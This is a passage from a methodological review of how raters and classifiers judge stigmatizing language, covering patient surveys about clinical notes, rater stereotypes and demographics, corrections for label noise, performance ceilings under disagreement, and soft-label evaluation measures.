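Clinical language is a harder case because the texts are private and the patients they describe have usually had no say in what counts as stigmatizing. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* (Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nine studies, only two of which drew on patients' views. The others relied on clinicians, experts, published guidelines or the researchers' own reading of the notes.

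The larger of those two was a survey by Fernández, Fossa and colleagues (2021), *Words Matter: What Do Patients Find Judgmental or Offensive in Outpatient Notes?* It covered 22,959 patients in three US health systems. Of these, 608 had felt only judged by something in their notes, 748 had felt only offended and 1,055 had felt both, a total of 10.5%. The review's figure of 43.8% for those who felt both is a share of the patients who felt judged or offended, not of all patients. These patients' reasons included disrespect and labels, but also errors and surprises.

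A Finnish survey found that a similar share of patients overall had felt offended by their health record, but the share was much higher among those with a stigmatized condition. Simola, Kujala and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers from 4,681 users of the national patient portal in *Understanding Patient-Reported Offenses in Electronic Health Records*. Among people who had received mental health care in the past two years, 25.4% had felt offended, compared with 9.9% of cancer patients and 11.6% of people treated for other conditions. The mental health patients were more often women and in poor health, and both were linked to feeling offended, which may explain part of the difference.

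The most common objections were to errors, disrespectful language and unnecessary information. Mental health patients more often objected to unnecessary information and to the professional's opinions and choice of words. These complaints are closer to what stigma researchers look for, although a patient can also be offended by a remark unrelated to stigma.

Researchers who start from the notes tend to find problems with wording. *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* sorts negative language in 600 notes into five categories, including disapproval, stereotyping and doubts about the patient's honesty ("He insists the pain is behind his knee"). Patients would probably recognize many of these problems. In *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes*, four groups that included patients and medical educators named very similar words to avoid,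 such as "denies", "claims" and "noncompliant".

Targets of stigma and other raters differ most when a text contains a factual error. Suppose a patient who hasn't had a drink in ten years finds "drinks heavily" in their medical record. The patient may consider this the most stigmatizing line in the record, but a rater or classifier that sees only the text has no basis for flagging it.

None of this research had patients and clinicians label the same notes. Patients in the surveys were remembering their own records and knew things about themselves that an outside rater could not. The 10.5% is a share of patients, so it can't be compared with the share of notes that a classifier flags. Researchers could compare the two groups directly by giving the same excerpts to physicians and to patients with the condition described, but those patients would not know whether the notes were accurate.

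### Raters' own stereotypes

Outsiders may miss stigma because they believe the stereotype. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) tested this idea with 857 American adults in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*. The participants first rated a typical member of each of eight groups, such as immigrants, Muslims and liberals, on traits like friendliness and intelligence. They then labeled 56 posts, seven about each group, as hate speech or not. The team chose posts from the social network Gab that earlier raters had disagreed about.

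Participants who considered a group more intelligent labeled more posts about it as hate speech. Each extra point on the eight-point scale was associated with 3% more hate labels. At that rate, if participants at the bottom of the scale flagged 3 of the seven posts, those at the top would flag about 3.7. Ratings of warmth, based on traits such as friendliness, made no significant difference. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that people may ignore attacks on groups they see as incompetent.

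The effect is small, and the study doesn't prove that stereotypes caused it. Political views could affect both what someone thinks of liberals and whether they see an attack on liberals as hateful. The study also relied on what people were willing to admit, and those with the strongest prejudices may have hidden them.

The participants also appeared to disagree more with others about groups they saw as less intelligent, but this result is harder to trust because the article's formula for disagreement counts agreements. This is probably a slip, but if the team used the formula as written, the finding would be reversed. The published version, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023), has the same formula.

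In a set of 27,665 Gab posts, 18 trained research assistants gave more hate labels, not fewer, to posts about groups that English texts associate less with competence. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues think trained raters watch for attacks on groups that are often targeted. Those groups may also receive more abuse. The research assistants did disagree more about such posts, and a classifier trained on their majority labels produced more false positives and more false negatives on them.

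The result could matter for illness and disability, although none of the eight groups in the first experiment was defined by either. According to the stereotype research the team used, Americans tend to see disabled people as warm but incompetent. Someone who shares that view may see only kindness in a stranger's amazement that a blind person dresses well, but disabled people gave such a comment an average toxicity rating of 8.40.

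### What comparisons between groups can show

A survey that gives the same texts to two groups can show which texts they answer differently on average, but it can't easily show that the stigmatized condition is the reason. Researchers can't assign people to be disabled, and disabled people may also differ from others in age, income or politics. Phutane and colleagues compared the two groups without adjusting for these differences.

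Experiments can settle narrower questions because researchers can vary what raters see. Chance and colleagues asked each rater about the same post twice, changing only its supposed author, so differences between raters can't explain why a rater's answers differed. However, raters saw both versions side by side and may have thought they were expected to answer differently. Showing each version to a random half of the raters would avoid this.

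A difference between the groups' average ratings also doesn't explain why people disagree. Disabled people may know something that others don't, as with blindness and migraines, or the two groups may judge the same facts differently. Ratings can't show which group is right, and whether affected people's labels should take priority is a separate question.

### From groups to individuals

Even when two groups really judge a text differently, knowing a person's group may not help much in predicting that person's judgment. Suppose 100 people who stutter and 100 people who don't stutter read the same comment.

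| | Call it stigmatizing | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| People who stutter | 60 | 40 |
| People who do not stutter | 40 | 60 |

The groups differ by 20 percentage points, which most researchers would consider large. But guessing that everyone who stutters would call the comment stigmatizing and everyone else would not is correct for only 120 of the 200 people, or 60%, compared with 50% when guessing without knowing who stutters. If a team asked one person who stutters, as the Turkish project did for its outside review, there would be a 40% chance that the person would call the comment not stigmatizing.

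The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group is true of each member. The opposite mistake is to conclude that the groups don't differ because guesses about individual members are poor.

Now suppose that each person has already labeled many similar comments, and that the people who flagged those are exactly the ones who flag this one. The past labels then predict all 200 answers correctly. Knowing who stutters doesn't improve the prediction, even though the 20-point difference remains.

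Real data on toxicity show something similar. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used 111,780 labels from 5,002 people, drawn from the dataset Gordon and colleagues used for jury learning. Their basic model had a separate component for each rater, trained on that rater's labels. They then added components shared by raters of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they also assigned raters to groups at random.

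The real groups did not significantly improve predictions. For women, macro-F1 was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. The individual components had probably already captured any useful information the groups could add.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a rater's demographics help a model predict their labels when it has no earlier labels from them. They combined five datasets with 147,297 labels for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and sentiment. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, to predict each person's label from the text alone, or from the text plus the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), their ID number, or both.

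For raters whose other labels were in the training data, demographics improved predictions somewhat, and the rater's ID improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the ID alone. For new raters, demographics made almost no difference.

The model seems to have used demographics mainly to identify individual raters. If only one rater in the data is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description is enough to identify her. Predictions improved most for raters with a unique combination of traits and did not improve consistently for those with a common one. This may also explain some of the improvement from demographics in the Reddit study, because its training data must also have included labels from nearly all of its raters.

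These results also suggest that asking a language model to label texts "as a disabled woman" is a poor substitute for asking disabled women. Without training, adding demographics to the prompt had inconsistent effects. A larger or newer model might do better, but the small differences between groups with the same traits limit how much any model could gain from demographics alone.

Neither study covered stigma or recorded whether raters had the condition a text was about. Orlikowski and colleagues expect group information to help more when the texts concern the raters' own group, and they cite research in which LGBTQ raters found homophobic comments more toxic than other raters did. They also cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics predicted individual ratings better than rater IDs did, so the result doesn't hold for every dataset and model.

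Raters' attitudes may be more useful to know than their demographics. In another study they cite, on sexism, raters' attitudes to the subject mattered more than their age or gender. For a comment about stuttering, it might therefore help to ask raters whether they stutter and whether they think people who stutter are less capable.

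## What accuracy and AUC hide when raters disagree

Suppose ten raters read a comment about stuttering, and six call it stigmatizing while four do not. Most teams would record the majority's answer as the reference label. A classifier that also answers "stigmatizing" gets full credit, although four of the ten raters disagree with it. If the raters split six to four on every text in the test set, a classifier could have an accuracy of 1.00 and still contradict 40% of the individual judgments.

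### Merged labels leave out the dissent

The choice of reference label can change a score a lot. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an automatic judge graded the same 168 images. The judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 against each person, but 0.73 against the majority of the four.

A team could avoid merging by comparing the classifier with every rater's label. But some of those labels are slips, and a classifier shouldn't lose points for disagreeing with a slip. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, propose a correction meant to remove the slips and keep the differences of opinion. They define a rater's primary label as the one the rater would choose most often after judging the same text many times, with no memory of earlier answers. For a task with two labels, the correction works as follows:

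1. Show some texts to the same raters twice and count how often they change their answer. Call this share r.
2. Calculate the flip rate, p_flip, which is how often a single label differs from the rater's primary label. Two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so r = 2 × p_flip × (1 − p_flip). Solving this gives p_flip = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
3. Correct each text's split. If a share p of the raters chose "stigmatizing", the corrected share is (p − p_flip) / (1 − 2 × p_flip).
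4. Draw at least ten simulated labels per text using the corrected shares, and score the classifier against all of them.

Suppose raters change their answer 18% of the time, and 40% of them call a text stigmatizing. The flip rate is (1 − √0.64) / 2 = 0.10, and the corrected share is (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.375. The correction moves the share away from one half because random slips make any split look more even than it is. A classifier that answers "not stigmatizing" would then agree with 62.5% of people, instead of the 60% in the raw labels.

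When the observed share is below the flip rate, the formula gives a negative number, which Gordon and colleagues replace with zero. With a flip rate of 0.10, a single dissenter on a panel of fifteen would not count, even if that person is the only one who stutters and would give the same answer every time. They reduce this risk by estimating a separate flip rate for each level of disagreement, since raters probably change their minds less often about clear cases.

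### A perfect classifier with an AUC of 0.73

Gordon and colleagues applied the correction to 1.8 million online comments that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had collected for a competition on detecting toxicity. The data include about 100,000 labels from raters who saw the same comment again. On comments where 55% to 60% of the labels were "toxic", raters changed their answer 29% of the time, which implies a flip rate of about 0.18. For a comment with six "toxic" labels and four "not toxic" ones, the correction changes the split from 60% to 40% into about 65% to 35%.

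They then scored an imaginary classifier, which they call an oracle, that always gives the majority's answer. It would get a perfect score on a standard test. The table shows its scores against individual labels, before and after the correction, for toxicity and four other tasks.

| Task | Measure | All labels counted | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | AUC | 0.70 | 0.73 |
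| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | Accuracy | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Objects in photos | Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The oracle did well at recognizing objects and word meanings, where people mostly agree, and much worse on toxicity and credibility. Its recall for toxic comments was 0.49, so just over half of the individual "toxic" labels were for comments that the majority had called not toxic. Merging the labels would have removed all of these "toxic" labels.

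Gordon and colleagues summarize the toxicity result as a fall in AUC from 0.95 to 0.73. The 0.95 is the best published score of a real model on the standard test, but the 0.73 belongs to the oracle, whose AUC fell from 1.00. The AUC of a real neural network they tested fell from 0.97 to 0.73. These figures date from 2021, but a newer model would not change the oracle's score because it depends only on the raters.

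The oracle's accuracy is the highest any classifier could reach, but its AUC is not, although Gordon and colleagues describe both as upper limits. Their oracle outputs only yes or no, so it gives the same output for a comment that 40% of people find toxic and one that nobody does, and AUC counts such a pair as a tie. A classifier that scored the first comment higher would get more credit for the pair and could reach an AUC above 0.73.

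The result also depends on the method used to estimate the flip rate. For the many datasets without repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues predict each rater's answers from those of similar raters and use the prediction errors as the flip rate. On the toxicity data, this method gave the oracle an AUC of 0.81 instead of 0.73.

They checked the correction on 577 comments that some raters had judged at least three times, using each rater's most frequent answer as the true one. The correction brought the oracle's AUC 36% closer to its value on those answers and its accuracy 27% closer, so most of the gap remained.

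Several assumptions could explain this. The formula assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both directions, but a rater who skims for trigger words will mostly make mistakes in one direction. It also assumes that texts with similar splits have the same flip rate and that raters don't remember their first answers. Gordon and colleagues add that someone who changes an answer might have accepted either one, so the classifier should get credit for either. And if the raters differ from the people who will use the system, the corrected score describes the wrong population.

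### How often raters contradict themselves

The correction needs repeated labels, which few teams collect. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported self-agreement. More than half of those were about machine translation.

A 2025 version of the paper also reports an original experiment. Sixteen American crowd workers labeled 50 texts for each of four tasks, then labeled them again two weeks later. Earlier raters had disagreed about these texts. Overall, workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time. The figure was 74.4% for judging whether a post was offensive, the task closest to stigma detection, and an earlier study of hate speech by some of the same researchers found 74.5%.

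With r = 0.256, the flip rate is 0.15, and correcting for it lowers an observed share of 40% to about 36%. The correction matters much more when comparing people. Two workers agreed on 68.3% of the offensiveness labels, but even with identical opinions they would have agreed on only 74.4% if they flipped labels at this rate. By the same formula, their primary labels differed in only about one case in eight, so most of the disagreement could have come from workers giving answers they would not have repeated.

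This is a reason not to treat every dissenting label as a perspective. But the changed answers may not all have been noise. The experiment used only disputed texts, on which a careful person may well be undecided, and 16 people are too few for precise figures. Raters can also change in the same direction. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored 250 texts a second time for how subjective they were. Their second scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own first scores (0.58 and 0.42). Random slips would not bring two people closer together like that, so something had probably changed how they both understood the task.

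Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that self-agreement would help separate subjective texts from ambiguous ones. People should disagree with each other on both kinds of text, but repeat their own answers only on the subjective ones. For offensiveness, 18% of the texts fit the subjective pattern and 30% fit the ambiguous one. But when two experts read the texts and classified them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, their classifications were not significantly associated with the patterns (p = 0.26). The experts also agreed poorly with each other, with a kappa of 0.26 for offensiveness. The patterns may still distinguish subjective texts from ambiguous ones, but the experiment did not confirm it.

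### Disagreement limits the best possible score

Even a classifier that knew exactly how people react to every text would make mistakes, because it would have to give one answer to people who disagree. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) uses simulated raters to estimate the score a system can reach at a given level of agreement. This matters for the Reddit study of drug stigma, where the classifiers that used only the text had AUCs of about 0.6. Those scores are well below 1.00, but disagreement among raters may have made a perfect score unattainable.

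If 60% of people call a text stigmatizing, the best single answer is wrong for 40% of them. Averaging this minimum error over all texts gives the lowest possible error rate. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) shows that the average is an unbiased estimate if the true shares are known, but a few raters per text are not enough to know them. Three raters who read the 60% text will be unanimous 28% of the time, and their average minority share is 24%, well below the true 40%. With one rater per text, the estimated error is zero. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) explains that labels distorted in other ways can make the estimate too high.

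The Reddit comments averaged 1.6 ratings each, far too few for this method. An agreement coefficient is an alternative because it reflects how much the true shares vary between texts. With perfect agreement, every text's share would be 0% or 100%, while raters would agree only by chance if all texts had the same share.

The calculation below uses two figures from the Reddit study, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12 and a "stigmatizing" share of 47%. It treats raters as interchangeable, meaning that random members of one pool label each text and the classifier doesn't know which members.

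The variance of a yes-or-no label here is 0.47 × 0.53 = 0.249. For such labels, alpha is approximately an intraclass correlation, which *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* describes as high when most of the variation comes from real differences between the things rated. Here 12% of the variance comes from differences between texts, so the shares have a variance of 0.12 × 0.249 = 0.030 and a standard deviation of 0.17.

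A beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, can describe how the shares vary across texts. *Interval estimation and optimal design for the within-subject coefficient of variation* uses the same link between this distribution's variance and the correlation of two ratings. With this mean and variance, the distribution's two parameters are 3.45 and 3.89. About two thirds of the texts then have a share between 30% and 64%, so most texts divide people fairly evenly.

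**Best accuracy.** The best classifier gives each text the more popular answer. Averaged over the distribution, that answer matches 64% of the labels.

**Best AUC.** The best ranking puts texts in order of their shares. Take two texts with shares a and b, where a is larger. The ranking is right if the first text gets a "yes" and the second a "no", which has probability a(1 − b). It is wrong if the labels are the other way round, with probability b(1 − a). The difference between these probabilities is simply a − b. Averaging over all pairs of texts gives

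best AUC = 1/2 + D / (4 × m × (1 − m))

where m is the overall share of positives and D is the average gap between the shares of two random texts. For this distribution D is 0.198, so the best AUC is 0.5 + 0.198 / 0.996 = 0.70.

The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of agreement, with half of all labels positive.

| Alpha | Two raters agree | Best accuracy | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
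| 0.12 | 56% | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 60% | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 0.33 | 67% | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 75% | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 0.80 | 90% | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Medical researchers have a similar problem, since even a perfect test can give only a patient's probability of falling ill. *Risk prediction for individual patients* simulates several distributions of risk. When risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which corresponds to an alpha of 0.33, the simulated AUC is 0.83, the same as in the table. It falls to 0.72 when the simulation includes only patients with a risk below one half. Similarly, a stigma test set of borderline texts will have a lower maximum AUC than one with many clear cases.

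Assuming a beta distribution makes little difference here. *How accurate can genetic predictions be?* finds the highest AUC that any distribution of disease risk allows. Doing the same with the Reddit figures gives a maximum AUC of 0.70 and a maximum accuracy of 0.68.

The value of alpha matters more, and 0.12 is a rough estimate because few comments had several ratings. An alpha of 0.20 would raise the best possible AUC to 0.76. Careless workers also lower alpha, so this ceiling applies to this set of labels and could be higher if more attentive raters labeled the same comments.

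With those reservations, the text-only results look better when compared with their ceilings. The best AUC was 0.61, roughly halfway from chance to the ceiling of 0.70. BERTweet's accuracy from text alone was 0.59, and no text-only model could be expected to score much above 0.64. The full model, which also used information about the rater, reached an accuracy of 0.69. It could exceed the text-only ceiling because its predictions for the same text could vary by rater.

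The table also shows that a classifier can exceed the agreement between raters, which many papers treat as the ceiling. At an alpha of 0.12, two raters agree on 56% of texts, but the best classifier matches a rater on 64%. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same in a large set of simulations, especially when raters were noisy and applied different standards. A good model can match a rater more often than a second rater does because it can predict what most people would say, without the second rater's individual quirks.

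### A high AUC from knowing the rater

When a model is given information about the rater, its AUC can rise for reasons unrelated to the texts. Suppose raters A and B label the same 100 comments, and A calls 90 of them stigmatizing while B calls only 10 stigmatizing. A model ignores the comments and assigns a score of 1 to every label from A and 0 to every label from B.

Of the 100 positive labels, 90 come from A, and of the 100 negative labels, 90 come from B. The model ranks a random positive above a random negative if the positive comes from A and the negative from B, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. It ranks 1% of pairs backwards and ties the other 18%. Ties count as half, so its AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

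But every comment gets the same score for a given rater, so the AUC within each rater's labels is 0.50. The scores don't separate the comments that A or B finds stigmatizing from the rest. Accuracy has the same weakness, since always predicting "yes" for A and "no" for B is right 90% of the time.

Real raters differ less than this, but still enough to affect AUC. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six people labeled TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. In the main phase, the share each rater marked as hostile ranged from 16% to 37%. If each of them labeled the same number of comments, a model given only their names and those rates would have a pooled AUC of 0.61, as high as the best text-only result in the Reddit study.

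The Reddit data allow a similar estimate. Among the 400 remaining workers, 53% reported drug use, and they called roughly 60% of comments stigmatizing, compared with roughly 30% for the others. Ignoring the text and scoring every label from a worker who reported drug use above every label from anyone else would give an AUC of about 0.65. The published models that combined text with demographics reached 0.63 to 0.67. The text did carry some information, since it gave an AUC of 0.61 on its own. But most of the combined models' performance could have come from knowing which workers tended to call comments stigmatizing. The study did not include a model based on demographics alone, which would have settled the question.

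Calculating AUC separately for each worker would also have helped, although the test set had only about 3.5 labels per worker. AUC would have been undefined for any worker whose test labels were all "yes", because there would be no negatives to compare with.

Knowing that a person has a low threshold is still useful when users can choose how much a filter hides. A system that predicts their general strictness will make many of them happier. It would be a poor guide for a moderator deciding which comments to review first, because that order depends on differences between comments.

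### The share of stigma and the cut-off

Disagreement about thresholds also affects the mix of labels in a test. On the mental health benchmark by Baes and colleagues, always answering "no stigma" is more accurate (383 / 470 = 0.815) than any of the language models. The table compares the models' answers to the bare question. For yes-or-no answers, AUC is the average of recall and the share of "no stigma" texts that the model got right.

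| System | Accuracy | F1 | AUC from yes-or-no answers | Texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no stigma" | 0.81 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 57% |

The useless program has the highest accuracy and the lowest F1. Among the models, DeepSeek ranks second by accuracy but last by F1 and AUC. It flagged fewer texts than the other models, and because few texts in the benchmark contain stigma, flagging less is enough to avoid many errors.

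The models' order by accuracy would change in a sample with enough stigma. If half of the texts contained stigma and the models made errors at the same rates, each model's accuracy would equal its figure in the AUC column, and GPT-5.5 would beat DeepSeek by 0.68 to 0.57. Their accuracy would be equal if about 36% of the texts contained stigma. In this benchmark the share is 19%, partly because of how the team chose the texts and partly because of what the raters counted as stigma. The doctoral student who joined in the third round saw stigma in 67% of that round's texts. With reference labels like that student's, the models that flag the most texts would have looked much better.

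AUC avoids part of this problem, since it doesn't depend on the mix of positives and negatives if the error rates stay the same. But it doesn't measure how many texts a system will flag. Halving every score leaves the order and the AUC unchanged, yet a platform that removes everything scoring above 0.5 might then remove nothing. Sets of yes-or-no answers can also have the same AUC but flag different numbers of texts. Claude's AUC on the benchmark was 0.66 both with the bare question and with examples added, but it flagged 184 texts with the bare question and 141 with the examples.

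When raters have different thresholds, no single cut-off suits them all. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, studied this with the dataset later used for jury learning, in which 17,280 Americans each rated 20 comments. They took scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, and chose the cut-offs that gave the best F1. A single cut-off for everyone had an accuracy of 0.37. A separate cut-off for each person raised the average accuracy to 0.68, which they describe as an 86% improvement. Separate cut-offs for demographic groups, such as age groups, raised accuracy by 21% at most. For 21.6% of the participants, the best cut-off was zero, which means flagging every comment.

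The rise in accuracy from 0.37 with a single cut-off to 0.68 with personal cut-offs exaggerates how much a platform would gain by offering personal ones. With the single cut-off, precision was 0.35, and precision and accuracy can both be that low only if the system flagged nearly everything and about a third of the ratings were positive. A system that flagged nothing would therefore have been right about two thirds of the time, almost as often as the personal cut-offs. F1 leaves out true negatives, so choosing a cut-off by F1 can favor flagging too much, which lowers accuracy. Kumar and colleagues also chose each person's cut-off using the same 20 ratings on which they scored it, which inflates the 0.68. Their data do still show that people want different cut-offs.

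### When a single score still ranks systems

A team that only wants to choose the better of two classifiers may not need to know how much of the error comes from the raters, because the better one could still score higher when both are tested against the same imperfect labels.

Comparing classifiers by AUC still works when the errors in the labels are random. Suppose 10% of the texts labeled "stigma" should have been labeled "no stigma", and 10% of those labeled "no stigma" should have been labeled "stigma". If the errors are unrelated to the classifiers' scores, each AUC moves a fifth of the way toward 0.5. A classifier with a true AUC of 0.90 gets 0.82, and one with 0.80 gets 0.74. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks, so the team needs more texts to detect it. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) derives the general formula and shows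 that the change also depends on whether the classifier ranks the mislabeled texts as well as it ranks the others.

Disagreement about stigma is often not random, and then the ranking of two classifiers can reverse when they are scored against individual raters instead of the majority label. Suppose a test has 100 texts, and the raters all agree on 80 and split 60 to 40 on the other 20. Classifier A gets all 80 clear texts right and matches the majority on 10 of the disputed ones. Classifier B gets 78 of the clear texts right and matches the majority on 16 of the disputed ones. B has higher accuracy against the majority label, 94% to 90%, but A agrees slightly more often with individual raters, 90% to 89.2% on average.

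| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Average agreement with individual raters | 0.900 | 0.892 |

B scores higher on the standard test because it matches narrow majorities more often. A agrees slightly more often with individual raters, because a mistake on a clear text contradicts all of them, while siding with a 40% minority contradicts only 60%. If that minority is mostly people with the stigmatized condition, B contradicts them more often than A does on the divided texts, and neither row shows this.

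Classifiers also need the same information for a fair comparison. BERTweet and the word count can be compared fairly on the Reddit comments when both use only the text, but a model that also uses information about the rater has a different task. Similarly, a higher AUC on one dataset is weak evidence that a system is better than one tested on another, because the datasets have different raters and different shares of clear cases.

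The right measure also depends on how the classifier will be used. AUC is a sensible choice for a system that ranks posts for human reviewers, who start at the top of the list and stop when they run out of time. A system that removes posts automatically has to be tested at the cut-off it will use, on a sample with a realistic share of stigmatizing posts.

Small differences between classifiers' scores are not very reliable. The mental health benchmark has only 87 texts with stigma, so a recall of 0.74 has a margin of error of about nine points. Large differences are more reliable. Baes and colleagues trained a small model on another team's chatbot interviews, and its accuracy on their benchmark was 0.31. The same model trained on the benchmark's own texts reached 0.75 on texts held back from training. A new panel of raters would have to change the labels of more than 100 of the 470 texts,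 all in favor of the model trained on interviews, to reverse that order.

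## Measures that keep the disagreement in the test

A test can compare a classifier's output with every rater's rating instead of one label per text. The classifier may have to predict how the raters will split, how each rater will respond, or how a particular group of raters will respond. An invented example shows how the scores work. Five people, three of whom have been addicted themselves, rate four posts about addiction. The last two columns give each classifier's estimate of the probability that the post is stigmatizing.

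| | "Stigmatizing" votes, lived experience (of 3) | "Stigmatizing" votes, others (of 2) | Share of all votes | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Post 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Post 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Post 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, both classifiers flag posts 1 and 2. Each matches the majority on all four posts (100% accuracy) and 16 of the 20 individual votes (80%). But the raters disagreed about posts 2 and 3, and A's probabilities for those posts are close to 1 and 0, while B's equal the shares of raters who found them stigmatizing.

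### Distance between predicted and observed shares

Researchers call the share of raters who chose each label a soft label. For post 2 it is 60% "stigmatizing" and 40% "not". In the formulas below, p is the observed share of "stigmatizing" votes and q is the classifier's probability. An early and still common way to compare them is cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

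Scores are in nats, and lower is better. A averages 0.93 over the four posts, and B averages 0.36. Nearly all of A's score comes from posts 2 and 3, because the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Rizzi and colleagues found in a 2024 assessment that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties, according to Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. For example, B predicts the 60/40 split on post 2 perfectly, but its score there is 0.67 nats (0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916), not zero. A classifier that output 0.52 for post 1, which all five raters found stigmatizing, would score 0.65. A near guess about a clear post therefore scores slightly better than a perfect prediction about a divided one. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, and it is infinite if a classifier outputs 0 for a post that even one rater flagged.

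Subtracting the lowest score any prediction could reach on each text solves the first problem. The result is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) uses for this purpose. A perfect prediction then scores zero, A scores 0.59 and B scores 0.03. The subtracted amount depends only on the raters, so the subtraction never changes which of two classifiers does better on the same test, but it matters when comparing scores across texts or datasets.

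Rizzi and colleagues considered Manhattan distance more suitable for yes-or-no labels. It adds up the differences for both labels:

Manhattan distance = |q − p| + |(1 − q) − (1 − p)| = 2 × |q − p|

The measure runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for a completely wrong one. A is off by 0.02 on posts 1 and 4 and by 0.78 on posts 2 and 3, an average of 0.40. B is off by 0.10 on posts 1 and 4 and by 0 on posts 2 and 3, an average of 0.05.

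If raters use a scale, some mistakes are worse than others. If every rater gives a post 4 out of 5 for stigma, a system that predicts 5 and a system that predicts 1 both have a Manhattan distance of 2, because neither put any probability on 4. Wasserstein distance measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. It compares the predicted and observed shares of ratings at or below each point on the scale except the last, and adds up the absolute differences. The system that predicted 5 has a Wasserstein distance of 1, and the system that predicted 1 has a distance of 3. For yes-or-no labels, Wasserstein distance is half the Manhattan distance.

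### When a vague prediction scores well

*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that a system that outputs about 0.5 for everything scores well on these distances for contested texts, because the votes are close to an even split. On posts 2 and 3, such a system would have a Manhattan distance of 0.20, far better than A's 0.78, without having learned anything about the posts. The paper therefore adds measures of whether a system can tell contested texts from clear ones and whether its probabilities match the votes (calibration). Calibration alone might not reveal this problem. Teams usually check it by grouping texts with similar predictions and comparing the average prediction with the average vote. In the example, half of all the votes are "stigmatizing", so a constant 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated.

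We can test whether a system recognizes contested texts by correlating its uncertainty with the raters' disagreement. Entropy can measure both. It is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.97 bits at a 60/40 split, and 1 bit at an even split. A's predictions all have the same entropy (0.08), so they don't show which posts divided people. B's have an entropy of 0.29 on the clear posts and 0.97 on the divided ones, which correlates perfectly with the raters' disagreement.

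This makes a difference with real models. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labeled by 100 people who decided whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or neither. One model learned from the majority labels, another from the share of people who chose each label, and a third from majority labels that were all made less certain by the same amount, a simple technique called label smoothing.

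| Training labels | Accuracy | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.769 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Majority, smoothed by 20% | 0.764 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Shares of 100 raters | 0.778 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

The three models had nearly the same accuracy. Smoothing improved the KL divergence a good deal but didn't change the entropy correlation, so the smoothed model had become less confident without learning where people disagree. The model trained on the shares had a built-in advantage on KL divergence, which it was trained to minimize, but not on entropy correlation. It also kept its lead when Kohli trained it on 80 of the raters and tested it on the other 20.

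Manhattan distance has a further fault when a text has few raters. Suppose 60% of people would find a post stigmatizing, but the dataset contains the vote of only one of them. A classifier that correctly outputs 0.6 will be off by 0.96 on average. A classifier that outputs 1 will be off by only 0.80, so it gets the better score for claiming a certainty that doesn't exist. Squaring the differences avoids this. The soft Brier score, which *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports along with Manhattan distance, is

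soft Brier score = (q − p)² + ((1 − q) − (1 − p))² = 2 × (q − p)²

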